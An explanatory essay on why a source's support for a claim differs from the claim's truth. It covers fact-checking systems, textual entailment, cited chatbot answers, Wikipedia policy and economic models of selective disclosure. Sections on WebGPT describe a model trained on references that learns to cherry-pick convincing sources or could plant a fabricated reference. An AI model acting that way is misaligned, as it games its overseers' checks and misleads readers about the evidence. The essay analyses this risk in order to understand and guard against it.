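# Checking whether sources support a claim and checking whether it is true

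## What it means for a claim to be supported and for it to be true

Fact-checking is finding out whether a claim, or statement about the world, is true. Journalists do it by hand, some at newspapers before publication and others at dedicated organisations such as the American site PolitiFact. Over the past decade or so, computer scientists have built programs that automate parts of this work, and chatbots such as ChatGPT now attach links to many of their answers so that readers can check them.

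Nearly all of these systems test a claim against documents. A source, such as an article, a report or a passage from either, supports a claim if a reader would agree that the claim holds according to that source. Support is therefore a relation between two pieces of writing, whereas a claim's truth depends on the world, regardless of what anyone has written. Supported claims are often true, which is why looking things up is useful, but a supported claim can be false if the source is wrong, was picked from many that disagree with it, or was made up.

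### How automated fact-checking works

Automated fact-checking programs imitate the work of journalists. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) illustrates this work with a PolitiFact article about a debate in September 2020, in which Donald Trump said he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had "brought back nothing". PolitiFact found that manufacturing gained about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, and 916,000 under Obama counting from the start of the recovery from the Great Recession. It rated the claim false. Checking a claim like this can take hours or days, because a journalist has to find the figures, judge how reliable each source is, decide where to start counting and compare the figures.

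Vlachos and Riedel proposed in 2014 that software could do this as a chain of separate tasks. The chain now usually runs like this:

1. Pick a claim. The program scans speeches or posts for statements that matter to the public and that available evidence could settle. "I woke up at 7 am today" drops out, because nobody can collect the evidence, and so does "cubist art is beautiful".
2. Retrieve documents. A search step picks passages that bear on the claim from Wikipedia, a collection of scientific papers or the open web.
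3. Predict a verdict. A model reads the claim next to the passages and assigns a label.
4. Justify the verdict. The program shows the passages it used or writes an explanation.

Recent systems keep this shape. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) a single language model runs every stage, starting by breaking a complex claim into smaller ones. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry for a newer task at the end of the chain, which is to write the full article that a professional fact-checker would publish, with citations. (The organisers hand over the verdict and the source documents in advance, so the program has only to write them up.)

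Stripped down, the chain has two parts. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) sets them out formally. Given a claim *c* and a collection of documents *D*, a retriever picks the most relevant documents, *E*, and a verifier then predicts a label *y*, which is Supports, Refutes or Not Enough Information:

*y* = *f*(*c*, *E*)

The state of the world can affect the verifier's label only through what someone wrote in *E*. If the same documents turned up in a world where the claim is true and in one where it is false, the verifier could not tell the two worlds apart.

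Treating a supported claim as true would do no harm if the source documents were always right, and most systems assume they are. Guo and colleagues observe that developers usually trust some source, such as an encyclopedia or search engine results, and define veracity as "coherence with the evidence". *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) states explicitly that the method takes evidence documents to be factual, so they have to be trustworthy. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for systems that do not assess their evidence.

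Researchers still sometimes describe checking for support as checking for truth. FEVER, a widely used test set, contains 185,445 claims that people labelled by comparing them with the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes the task as predicting the "veracity" of claims, but the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info" record how each claim relates to Wikipedia.

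### Answers with citations

Chatbots that cite sources use the same parts, though the order varies. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on such systems. Among the methods that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve first and then write, 18% write first and then search for a source to support each statement, and 4% search while writing. In the remaining 20%, the user supplies the documents.

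Testing the result requires returning to the verdict step. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran further tests on the companies' models. They split answers into small claims and had a language model judge whether the text of a web page supported each one. The citation right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page the search returned.

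All of these figures measure support. According to Schreieder and colleagues, measures of attribution (citing sources meant to support a statement) test whether a text traces back to its sources, without "assessing factual correctness". They recommend always measuring correctness separately. Researchers still mostly leave correctness to human judges, but they usually measure attribution with a model trained to recognise textual entailment.

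### Textual entailment

Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined the task of recognizing textual entailment for a competition run by the research network PASCAL, in *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). A system gets two fragments, a text T and a hypothesis H, and has to decide whether people would infer H from T. Under the definition that became standard, T entails H when a typical reader of T would conclude that H is "most likely true". This definition appears in *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the rules of a later round at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

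This is looser than entailment in logic, where T entails H only if T cannot be true without H being true. "Pat is a fluffy cat" entails "Pat is a cat" in this strict sense. In one of the 2005 examples, the text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Dagan and colleagues noticed that he might have been badly wounded in 1993 and died of his wounds in 1994. They still marked the pair as entailed, because a very probable inference is enough.

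Under the NIST rules, annotators may use background knowledge to help them get from T to H, but that knowledge is not enough by itself, so they may not pass a hypothesis merely because they know it is true. One hypothesis in that round was "Lance Armstrong is a Tour de France winner". One sentence marked as entailing it is an August 2005 news item about a French newspaper's report, which Armstrong denied, that he had used a banned drug to help win his first Tour. The sentence presupposes that he won, so a reader would infer it. The annotators did not have to judge whether the victory should stand.

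The early rounds asked for a yes or a no. In 2008 the organisers made a three-way judgement part of the main task, and Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, give examples of each label:

- Entailment: an obituary reports that the drummer Spencer Dryden passed away and that "he was 66". Hypothesis: Dryden died at 66.
- Contradiction: a news item reports that falling food prices pushed UK inflation down. Hypothesis: food prices are on the increase.
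- Unknown: a tornado tore through an Iowa boy scout camp and killed four people. Hypothesis: it killed four boy scouts. (Perhaps it did, but the four could have been adults.)

Other datasets call the third label "neutral", and it corresponds to "not enough info" in FEVER.

The label depends little on the facts. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how a set of 570,152 sentence pairs was built. Workers were given the caption of a photograph, told that they would not see the photograph, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of it, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the paper's examples were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Although workers were asked what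 was true of the photograph, the labels would have been the same if the original caption had been wrong and there had been no dogs in the field.

The typical reader is not a fixed standard either. Bowman and colleagues had about a tenth of the pairs relabeled, so that each of these had five labels. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%. Annotators used all three possible labels when judging whether a "smiling costumed woman" with an umbrella is a happy woman in a fairy costume.

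The same claim can also get a different label when its source changes. *TRUE* (2022) describes a dataset, VitaminC, made from corrections to Wikipedia. For an edited sentence, annotators wrote one claim that the old version supports and the new version refutes, and another that the old version refutes and the new version supports. Each claim therefore has two opposite labels, each correct for its source.

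### "According to P, s"

For AI systems that write their own sentences, the most careful definition of support is Attributable to Identified Sources, from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021). The definition starts with a single sentence and builds up from there.

The sentence, *s*, has to be a standalone proposition, which is a declarative sentence that one can interpret knowing only when it is uttered. "He was 25 years old" fails because it doesn't identify "he". "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because Harrison was 25 for only one year and the sentence doesn't specify when. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes. In conversation, a chatbot will normally give the short version, so the definition has a preliminary step that uses the preceding turns to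 rewrite the reply as a full sentence with the same meaning. If no clear meaning emerges, the reply fails at this step.

Next, the system must supply some passages, *P*, from a larger collection. In the worked example, the collection is Wikipedia and *P* is one paragraph, which gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968.

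The sentence *s* is attributable to *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The paragraph doesn't give Harrison's age at the release, but a hearer can work out that he turned 25 in February 1968 and was still 25 that November. The hearer will agree that according to the paragraph he was 25, so the sentence is attributable to it.

No generic hearer exists, so Rashkin and colleagues trained nine annotators and had five of them judge each item. An annotator first sees the system's output without the source and decides whether it makes sense, then sees the source and decides whether it supports all of the information in the output. If even one detail is unsupported, the whole output counts as unsupported. Some cases are still borderline. For example, a reader can add the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) and conclude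 that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only if they know that those three films are the trilogy.

Suppose somebody changes Harrison's birth year in the paragraph to 1941. "According to *P*, George Harrison was 27" then passes, and the true answer, 25, fails. The definition is meant to work this way. Rashkin and colleagues say that they avoid absolute judgements about factuality, and that anyone who wants such judgements would need further measures, for example of the quality of the source. They take the source as given and leave the system's builder to choose trustworthy sources.

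### Four combinations

A supported claim can be true or false, and so can an unsupported one. For example, someone might claim that a bus leaves a certain stop at 9:15, with the timetable on the shelter wall as the source.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | The timetable lists a 9:15, and the bus comes. | The timetable lists a 9:15, but the company cancelled it last month. |
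| **The source does not support it** | The timetable lists no 9:15, because the company added the bus after printing it. | The timetable lists no 9:15, and no bus comes. |

A test of support identifies a claim's row in the table, but a person deciding whether to walk to the stop needs to know its column, which is whether the claim is true. The bottom row also combines sources that contradict a claim with sources that don't address it, and the absence of a claim from a source is only weak evidence about whether it is true. Guo and colleagues point out that even the largest databases of facts are so incomplete that a claim missing from them is not necessarily false.

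### The prover and the checker

In a cited answer, whoever makes the claim also chooses the evidence the reader will check it against, whereas the passenger at the bus stop reads whatever timetable is posted there. The prover, human or AI, makes a claim and supplies the evidence for it. The checker, human or automated, accepts or rejects the claim based on that evidence.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early OpenAI system of the same name, in which a language model answered questions by searching Bing, following links and quoting extracts from the pages it opened. It then wrote an answer from those extracts, which became its references. Human labelers compared pairs of answers and said which they preferred, using the references to judge accuracy without "a difficult and subjective process of independent research". Their instructions stressed trustworthy references,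 but they still worked from what the model had collected. OpenAI used their preferences to train a second model that scored answers. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, so its answers were selected for how much the people checking them were predicted to like them.

A source's support for a claim is some evidence that the claim is true, but does not prove it. Amani and colleagues studied ChatGPT conversations and used a language model to score claims for factuality out of 5. Claims that the adjacent citation supported averaged 3.47, while claims without support in any page the search returned averaged 2.84. A checker that reads only the cited pages also sees only part of what ChatGPT saw, because the searches returned about 43 web addresses per question on average and the answers cited about 13% of them. Checking whether a claim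 is true would mean tracing it to its citation, finding the supporting passage, and judging whether the source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found no current benchmark that audits all of these steps.

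## What else must hold before truth follows from support

WebGPT's developers and Wikipedia's volunteer editors knew that a supported claim can be false, but chose to check support anyway. They had good reasons, though both groups ran into problems with this choice.

### The case for checking support

Judging whether a claim is true can be very hard, because the claim may be technical, subjective or vague. Nakano and colleagues argue that it is much easier to judge how well a set of sources supports it. It is also easier to write unambiguous instructions for that job, so labelers should agree more often and the model should need fewer labels. Readers can also follow the references and look into a claim themselves.

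The instructions for WebGPT's labelers put this into practice. A labeler comparing two answers was to rate how trustworthy the references were, mark how well supported each claim was, and then give an overall preference, starting with whether the answer contained unsupported information. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. A comparison still took about ten minutes. Two labelers agreed 73% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. (That figure is for the overall preference, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement came from having references.)

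The same team also compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers on Reddit. For this comparison, they removed the citations and told new contractors to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them. The team considered these results less meaningful than the ones with references, partly because judging accuracy often takes expertise even with a search engine.

### "Verifiability, not truth"

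Wikipedia faces the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Anyone can edit it, and when two strangers disagree about a fact, neither has much reason to accept the other's word. For years its policy was that "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". Editors could add a statement only if a reliable source had already published it, however sure they were that it was true. According to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write for each other, this moves the dispute "from truth itself to which sources to use". Wikipedia's essay *Verifiability, and truth*, which gives some contributors' views rather than official policy, describes this as handing responsibility for establishing the facts to third parties whom editors can trust.

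"Threshold" meant a minimum: a statement needed a source to be included, but having one did not guarantee inclusion. Many people read the slogan differently, and in 2011 editors debated a proposal to move it out of the policy's opening and explain it further down. Wikipedia's *verifiability rfc* (2011), a "request for comment", records comments from supporters of the change. One had always read the line as permission to include falsehoods as long as they had a source. Another said that newcomers often read little beyond the first sentence, conclude that Wikipedia doesn't care about truth, and leave. A third complained that people quoted the slogan to shut down discussions of whether a source was accurate. Some supporters liked the slogan and wanted to keep it, but with enough explanation to prevent misreading.

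The slogan now appears only in a footnote to Wikipedia's verifiability policy, but the rule behind it still applies. Editors may not add material just because they know it is true. The policy also lets them leave out material that has a source.

Wikipedia requires much more than a document that supports the claim, so it is a poor precedent for software that only compares the two. Its sources must be independent and have a reputation for checking facts. When reliable sources disagree, an article must present each view in rough proportion to its prominence. An exceptional claim needs several high-quality sources. Even so, the essay *Verifiability, and truth* acknowledges that false information has got into Wikipedia simply because a reliable source published it first, and it advises editors to look up a source's own sources and search for opposing views.

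### What training on references rewards

If WebGPT read a page that contradicted its answer and didn't quote it, labelers wouldn't penalize the omission unless they happened to know better. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick" references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly reflect the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. As one remedy, they suggest training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

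The labelers' judgements of trustworthiness were also a weak safeguard. For most of the project, labelers could skip those ratings in nine out of ten comparisons, and only the overall preference was used in training. In TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, one question was whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true and quoted an unreliable source, in an example the researchers chose to show a failure. The largest WebGPT model's answers to TruthfulQA were true 75% of the time, a better result than that of GPT-3, the model it was built from, which had no browser. References helped, but the researchers also warn that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so people may rely on it too much when it is wrong.

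A model could go further and write the source itself. WebGPT had live access to the web during training, and Nakano and colleagues point out that if it had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia "to construct a reliable-looking reference". If it had done this by chance and the resulting answer had scored well, reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent) would probably have made it a habit. The researchers thought the risk was very low at the time because WebGPT could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links.

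AI agents can now edit Wikipedia, which WebGPT could not do. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* (2026) describes an account, run by an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, that edited Wikipedia in March 2026 and created several articles before volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated and blocked the account. Nothing suggests that the agent was planting references for its own answers. Later that month, editors barred text generated by language models from both new and existing articles (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web, for wider security reasons (Kitson, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, 2026).

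### From support to truth

Even if a checker never makes a mistake about support, whether we can conclude that a supported claim is true depends on the kind of entailment the checker tests for.

Under strict logical entailment, only the truth of the source is in question. Say a register gives Ana's year of birth as 1990 and Ben's as 1992, and the claim is that Ana was born before Ben. The claim cannot be false if both entries are right, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt the register. In general, if documents *E* strictly entail a claim *c*, then

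P(*c*) ≥ P(*E*)

where P(*E*) is the probability that everything the argument takes from the documents is true. Learning more can change how much someone trusts the register, but it cannot break the step from the register to the claim.

Textual entailment requires only a very probable inference, so a claim can be false even when every word of the source is true. For example, a news item about a 1993 shootout supports the conclusion that Cardinal Posadas Ocampo died in 1993. If a death certificate for him dated January 1994 had turned up, that conclusion would have been wrong, though the news item would still have been accurate.

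A claim can be 95% likely given *E* and still be certainly false given *E* together with some further fact *F*. Because the claim is false whenever both hold, *F* can hold in at most 5% of the cases where *E* does. A reader who came across *E* without anyone selecting it therefore has little reason to worry about such a fact. But if someone who knew *F* chose to show *E* and leave *F* out, the reader can no longer rely on the 5% limit to judge how often such a fact is missing.

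When a checker accepts a claim, then, what it can vouch for is the statement "these documents support the claim". Getting from there to "the claim is most likely true" takes two further conditions:

- Reliability: what the documents say is true.
- Completeness: the evidence shown includes whatever would change the verdict.

The conditions overlap somewhat. If a bus timetable still lists a 9:15 that the company cancelled last month, the problem can be described as an error in the timetable or as a missing cancellation notice. Keeping the conditions separate is still useful because the remedies differ. A more careful publisher would improve reliability, while searching for notices would improve completeness.

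Completeness also matters within a single document. An essay in The Signpost (2025) asks editors to swear that what they write comes from "the source, the whole source, and nothing but the source", in the same proportions as the original. An editor who kept this oath could not quote only the favourable half of a report but could still pick the one report that disagrees with all the others, so Wikipedia needs a separate rule about giving each view its due weight.

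The table compares how three kinds of checker handle support and the two extra conditions.

| | Most automated checkers | WebGPT's labelers | Wikipedia's editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Test it | Judge it claim by claim | Require a source that states the information explicitly |
| Reliability | Assume it | Rate the references, without independent research | Require a reputation for fact-checking, and argue about doubtful sources |
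| Completeness | Leave it to the search step | See only what the model collected | Require due weight for each published view |

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a better checker can achieve by itself. Let *s* be the share of accepted claims that are really supported, *r* the share of supported claims that are true, and *u* the share of unsupported claims that are true. Then

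truth rate = *s*·*r* + (1 − *s*)·*u*

Suppose *s* = 0.9, *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.5, which are invented values. Of 100 accepted claims, 90 are supported, and 72 of those are true. The checker accepted the other ten even though they are unsupported, and five of them happen to be true. So 77 of the 100 claims are true, a truth rate of 0.77.

A perfect checker would let through only supported claims (*s* = 1), which raises the rate to 0.80. Keeping the imperfect checker but improving the evidence until 95% of supported claims are true (*r* = 0.95) raises the rate to 0.905. Improving the checker alone cannot raise the rate above *r*.

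The comparison comes out the other way when support is poor to begin with. Most of the chatbot citations that Amani and colleagues tested didn't support the claim they followed, so it is worth running the same numbers with *s* = 0.4:

| | *s* = 0.9 at the start | *s* = 0.4 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Perfect checker (*s* = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Better evidence (*r* = 0.95) | 0.905 | 0.68 |
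| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With these values, the two improvements help equally when two thirds of accepted claims are supported. Fixing the checker helps more when the share is lower, and fixing the evidence helps more when it is higher. A developer whose product often cites pages that don't support its claims is therefore right to start with the checker.

The formula combines reliability and completeness in a single value, *r*, so "better evidence" could mean more accurate sources, a fuller search or both.

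Training may also change *s* and *r* together, although the formula treats them as separate. Suppose a developer trains a model against the checker until every claim has support, but the model achieves this partly by picking convincing but unrepresentative pages, so *r* drops from 0.80 to 0.75. The truth rate then falls to 0.75, even though every claim passes the check. In this example, perfect support improves the truth rate only if *r* stays above 0.77.

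Stricter checking can lower the truth rate even without cherry-picking. If the unsupported claims are mostly uncited common knowledge, *u* may be higher than *r*, and removing them then makes the remaining claims less likely to be true. This is probably unusual in chatbot answers, given that Amani and colleagues' language model rated supported claims as more factual on average than unsupported ones.

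### Is support all anyone has?

One could object that the only way to check the extra conditions is to check support again. When PolitiFact looked into Trump's claim about manufacturing jobs, it compared the claim with employment figures, which are themselves a document. To find out whether those figures are reliable, someone would have to read another document describing how the statisticians collected them. On this view, checking whether a claim is true is just checking whether a larger set of documents supports it.

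A source's reliability is itself a fact about the world, and the evidence for it usually comes from records. During Wikipedia's debate in 2011, an editor called Sjakkalle argued that a source that is wrong about a statement isn't reliable for that statement, however good it is otherwise. That seems correct, but an editor can apply it only with other evidence that the source is wrong. Avoiding the word "truth" doesn't solve this problem either. *The Truth of Wikipedia* (Tkacz, 2012) disputes the common view that Wikipedia has replaced truth with a "neutral point of view".

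Some supporting records are better evidence than others, partly because records differ in how they are tied to events. Suppose a bus carries a device that logs the time whenever the doors open at a stop. If the log has an entry for 9:15 this morning, that is because the bus was there, and if the bus had broken down there would be no entry. The timetable on the shelter would look the same whether or not the bus came. A reader might agree that both documents support the claim that a bus came at 9:15 this morning, but the log is much better evidence.

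The usual measure of the difference is the probability that the record would exist if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would exist if the claim were false. This ratio is large for the log. It is 1 for the timetable once the passenger knows that the company scheduled a 9:15, so reading the timetable again gives no evidence about whether this morning's bus broke down. It is also about 1 for a page that someone forged to back up a claim, since the forger would have written it whether or not the claim was true. A checker that only compares the wording of the claim and the page cannot work out this ratio, because the ratio depends on how the page came to exist.

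Records also differ in whether they are independent. Wikipedia's *Verifiable but not false* describes a common case in which five major newspapers carry the same mistake about an event and later reports correct it. Suppose a newspaper gets this sort of fact right 90% of the time, and a reader starts out with no idea whether the claim is true. One report makes it 90% likely. If five newspapers investigated separately and agree, the probability rises to about 99.998%. If four copied the fifth, it stays at 90%. A checker would find five supporting documents in both cases.

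Wikipedia bans citing websites that copy Wikipedia, which guards against an extreme version of this problem, where an editor's own sentence comes back as its source. Its rules work less well when many publications repeat an old mistake. ArtsJournal's *Wikipedia, Truth, Verifiability And 'Undue Weight'* recounts how Timothy Messer-Kruse, a historian of the Haymarket bombing of 1886, found a serious factual error in a Wikipedia article on the subject. He corrected it and cited the primary sources he had studied, but other editors undid his changes within minutes. Wikipedia's policy tells editors to rely mainly on secondary sources, such as historians' books, and to give each view space according to its prominence. Under those rules, a dozen books that repeat one mistake can outweigh a court record from the time.

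The rules have some merit even here. A volunteer can't easily tell whether a stranger has read an archive correctly or has picked out the pages that suit a theory, whereas a published history has usually had an editor and some critical readers. However, an article can stay wrong until the books change. To learn what happened at Haymarket, a reader would do better to ask where the books got their account and whether any of them drew on the court record.

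## Theory of a party that chooses which evidence to show

WebGPT's developers worried that training on references would teach the model to pick convincing ones over ones that fairly reflect the evidence. Economists had been studying the same problem since about 1980. They asked how much a buyer can learn from a seller, an investor from a company manager, or a judge from a prosecutor, when the one presenting the evidence wants a particular answer and chooses what to show.

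### One document out of twenty

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each document about it independently supports it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. A checker who draws one document at random and finds that it supports the claim can be 90% sure the claim is true, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.

Now suppose a prover searches 20 such documents and shows the checker one. If the claim is true, the prover will almost certainly find a supporting document. If it is false, the probability that at least one of the 20 supports it anyway is

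1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

So when the prover produces a supporting document, the probability that the claim is true is only 1 / (1 + 0.88), or about 0.53, even though the document may be identical to the one the checker would have drawn at random. With five documents to search, the probability would be 0.71, and with ten it would be 0.61.

A prover's failure to find anything is much stronger evidence. It almost never happens with a true claim, so the checker can be nearly certain that the claim is false. But it happens with only 12% of false claims.

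The checker can do better by asking for more documents, since a false claim rarely has many on its side:

| Supporting documents the prover must show, out of 20 | Chance of finding that many for a false claim | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Four documents that the prover picked are worth slightly less than one that the checker drew at random.

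These figures assume that the documents are independent. If all 20 copy a single original, the prover has nothing to choose between, because either all of them support the claim or none do. One supporting document then makes the claim 90% likely again, and five make it no more likely. Suppose instead that there are four independent originals, each of which appears in five documents. The chance that at least one original supports a false claim is 0.34, so one supporting document makes the claim 74% likely, compared with 53% when all 20 documents are independent. But a prover who has one supporting document now has at least five, so asking for five also gives 74%, compared with 96% for independent documents. Copying therefore leaves the prover less room to select, but it also makes a count of documents nearly useless unless the checker can trace them to their originals.

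### When silence gives the prover away

The checker in this example can't see the other 19 documents. Under some conditions, though, a checker can learn everything the prover knows, even if the prover would prefer to hide some of it.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may put any true statement on the label, however vague, or leave the label off. Suppose the label reads "at least six apples". If the box held more than six, the seller could have written a higher number and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box without a label is empty. A seller who expects this reasoning can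 do no better than reveal the exact number.

Grossman wanted to know what a law that forces sellers to disclose would add to a law against lying. In this model it adds nothing, even when the seller has a monopoly and will never meet the buyers again. But the argument relies on several assumptions:

- The seller's statements are true. Grossman justifies this by supposing that anyone can count the apples after the sale at no cost, so an honest seller would guarantee the label and buyers would disbelieve a seller who refused.
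- The seller knows the number, and buyers know that the seller knows it.
- Disclosing costs nothing.
- Buyers know which way the seller would like to mislead them, and they draw the right conclusion from a vague label.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one but can't misreport any. The proof is short. Whatever data the salesman has, he could show all of it, so any other report he makes must leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product. But a buyer who interprets reports correctly doesn't overestimate products on average. If some reports made a product look better than the full data would, others would have to make it look worse, and the salesman would never make those. So the reports can't hide anything that matters to the buyer. (Another possible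 outcome is that the buyer ignores every report and the salesman makes only empty ones. Milgrom sets this aside because a real buyer would hardly ignore precise information.)

Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" because the buyer assumes that whatever is missing is as bad as it could be. He also points out that the result requires the buyer to be able to verify not only the data but also the statement "I have reported everything I know."

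A second version of Milgrom's model is more like an answer with citations. The salesman has *N* observations, but the buyer has time to look at only *k*. In the outcome Milgrom describes, the salesman shows the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no more favourable than the worst one shown. The example with 20 documents is much the same game, with *N* = 20 and *k* = 1. The salesman doesn't fool the buyer, because the buyer knows *N*, but the buyer still knows less than the salesman.

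### When the checker doesn't know what the prover has

Milgrom suggested making *N* something that the buyer can't verify, but didn't pursue the idea. A few years later, Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. The model now named after Dye gives one answer. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, explains that a prover in this model either has a piece of evidence or has none, and a prover who has none can't prove that they have none. A prover with bad evidence can therefore pass for one with no evidence.

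Suppose only half of the apple sellers have counted their apples, each box is equally likely to hold any number from 0 to 100, and buyers pay for the number of apples they expect. An unlabelled box no longer has to be empty, because it may come from a seller who never counted. Sellers who counted 41 apples or fewer now leave the label off, and buyers pay for about 41 apples when they see no label. Out of 100 boxes, 50 come from sellers who didn't count and hold 50 apples on average. About 21 come from sellers who counted but left the label off, and these hold about 20 on average. Together, the 71 unlabelled boxes average about 41 apples.

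So a seller with ten apples gets paid for 41. Sellers who never counted are underpaid, because their boxes hold an average of 50 apples but sell for the price of 41.

If nine in ten sellers have counted their apples, buyers trust silence less. They pay for only about 24 apples when a box is unlabelled, and among sellers who have counted, only those with 23 or fewer stay quiet. If every seller has counted, the price of an unlabelled box falls to zero and Grossman's result holds again.

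Rappoport proves a general version of this pattern, for provers who may hold many kinds of evidence. One prover has more evidence than another if the first could imitate the second by leaving something out. When a checker comes to think the prover is relatively more likely to be a kind that has more evidence, it responds less favourably to every message, whatever its own preferences. The game can have several outcomes, and the theorem concerns the one that is best for the checker. Provers therefore always prefer to seem short of evidence. Rappoport connects this to a "CSI effect" in criminal trials. Jurors who know what a laboratory could have tested will wonder why the prosecutor has no results to show, and a 2009 study found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence.

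Readers of cited answers are mostly in the situation Dye describes. If an answer cites no page against its claim, the chatbot may have found none or may have left some out. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers cite only a small share of the addresses its searches return, so readers have more reason to be suspicious of a one-sided list. If chatbots showed everything their searches returned, readers would be closer to the buyer in Milgrom's first model, but they would have to read a lot more and still wouldn't know what the searches had missed.

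### Choosing what to investigate

A prover who must report every result can still gain by deciding what to look into. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge, who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, but must by law report the results in full.

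Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. Each of these 60 is 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts them all. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the paper assumes she does what the prosecutor wants.) She acquits the other 40, who are all innocent.

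The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and makes no mistake in reasoning. Her beliefs have to average out to the 30% she started with, and they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor benefits because he cares only about the verdict, so he loses nothing when the judge becomes surer that someone she would have acquitted anyway is innocent. The judge doesn't benefit, because her verdict is right for 70 of the 100 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

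The result depends on the judge knowing which investigation the prosecutor ran. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same even if the prosecutor may withhold results, as long as anything he presents is genuine. A judge who knows that a test took place but hears nothing about it can reason like Grossman's apple buyers.

Some institutions make the choice of investigation visible. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention medical journals, which accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. They also mention *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court case that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused.

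An AI system makes similar choices when it words a search query, picks a database or decides when to stop searching. A search for "benefits of fasting" tends to return different pages from a search for "risks of fasting", and an answer could cite every page from the first search without giving a balanced picture. Readers who can't see the queries are worse off than the judge, because they don't know which investigation they are looking at and so can't work out how much weight to give a favourable result.

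### Two provers with opposite interests

Courts rely on a second party who wants the opposite verdict. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that such competition brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker reasons well about the parties' motives and knows enough about the subject and what the parties want. The apple buyers, for example, learn the number from a single seller. If the decision maker is naive or badly informed, competition is generally not enough, but it can make up for some of these weaknesses when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

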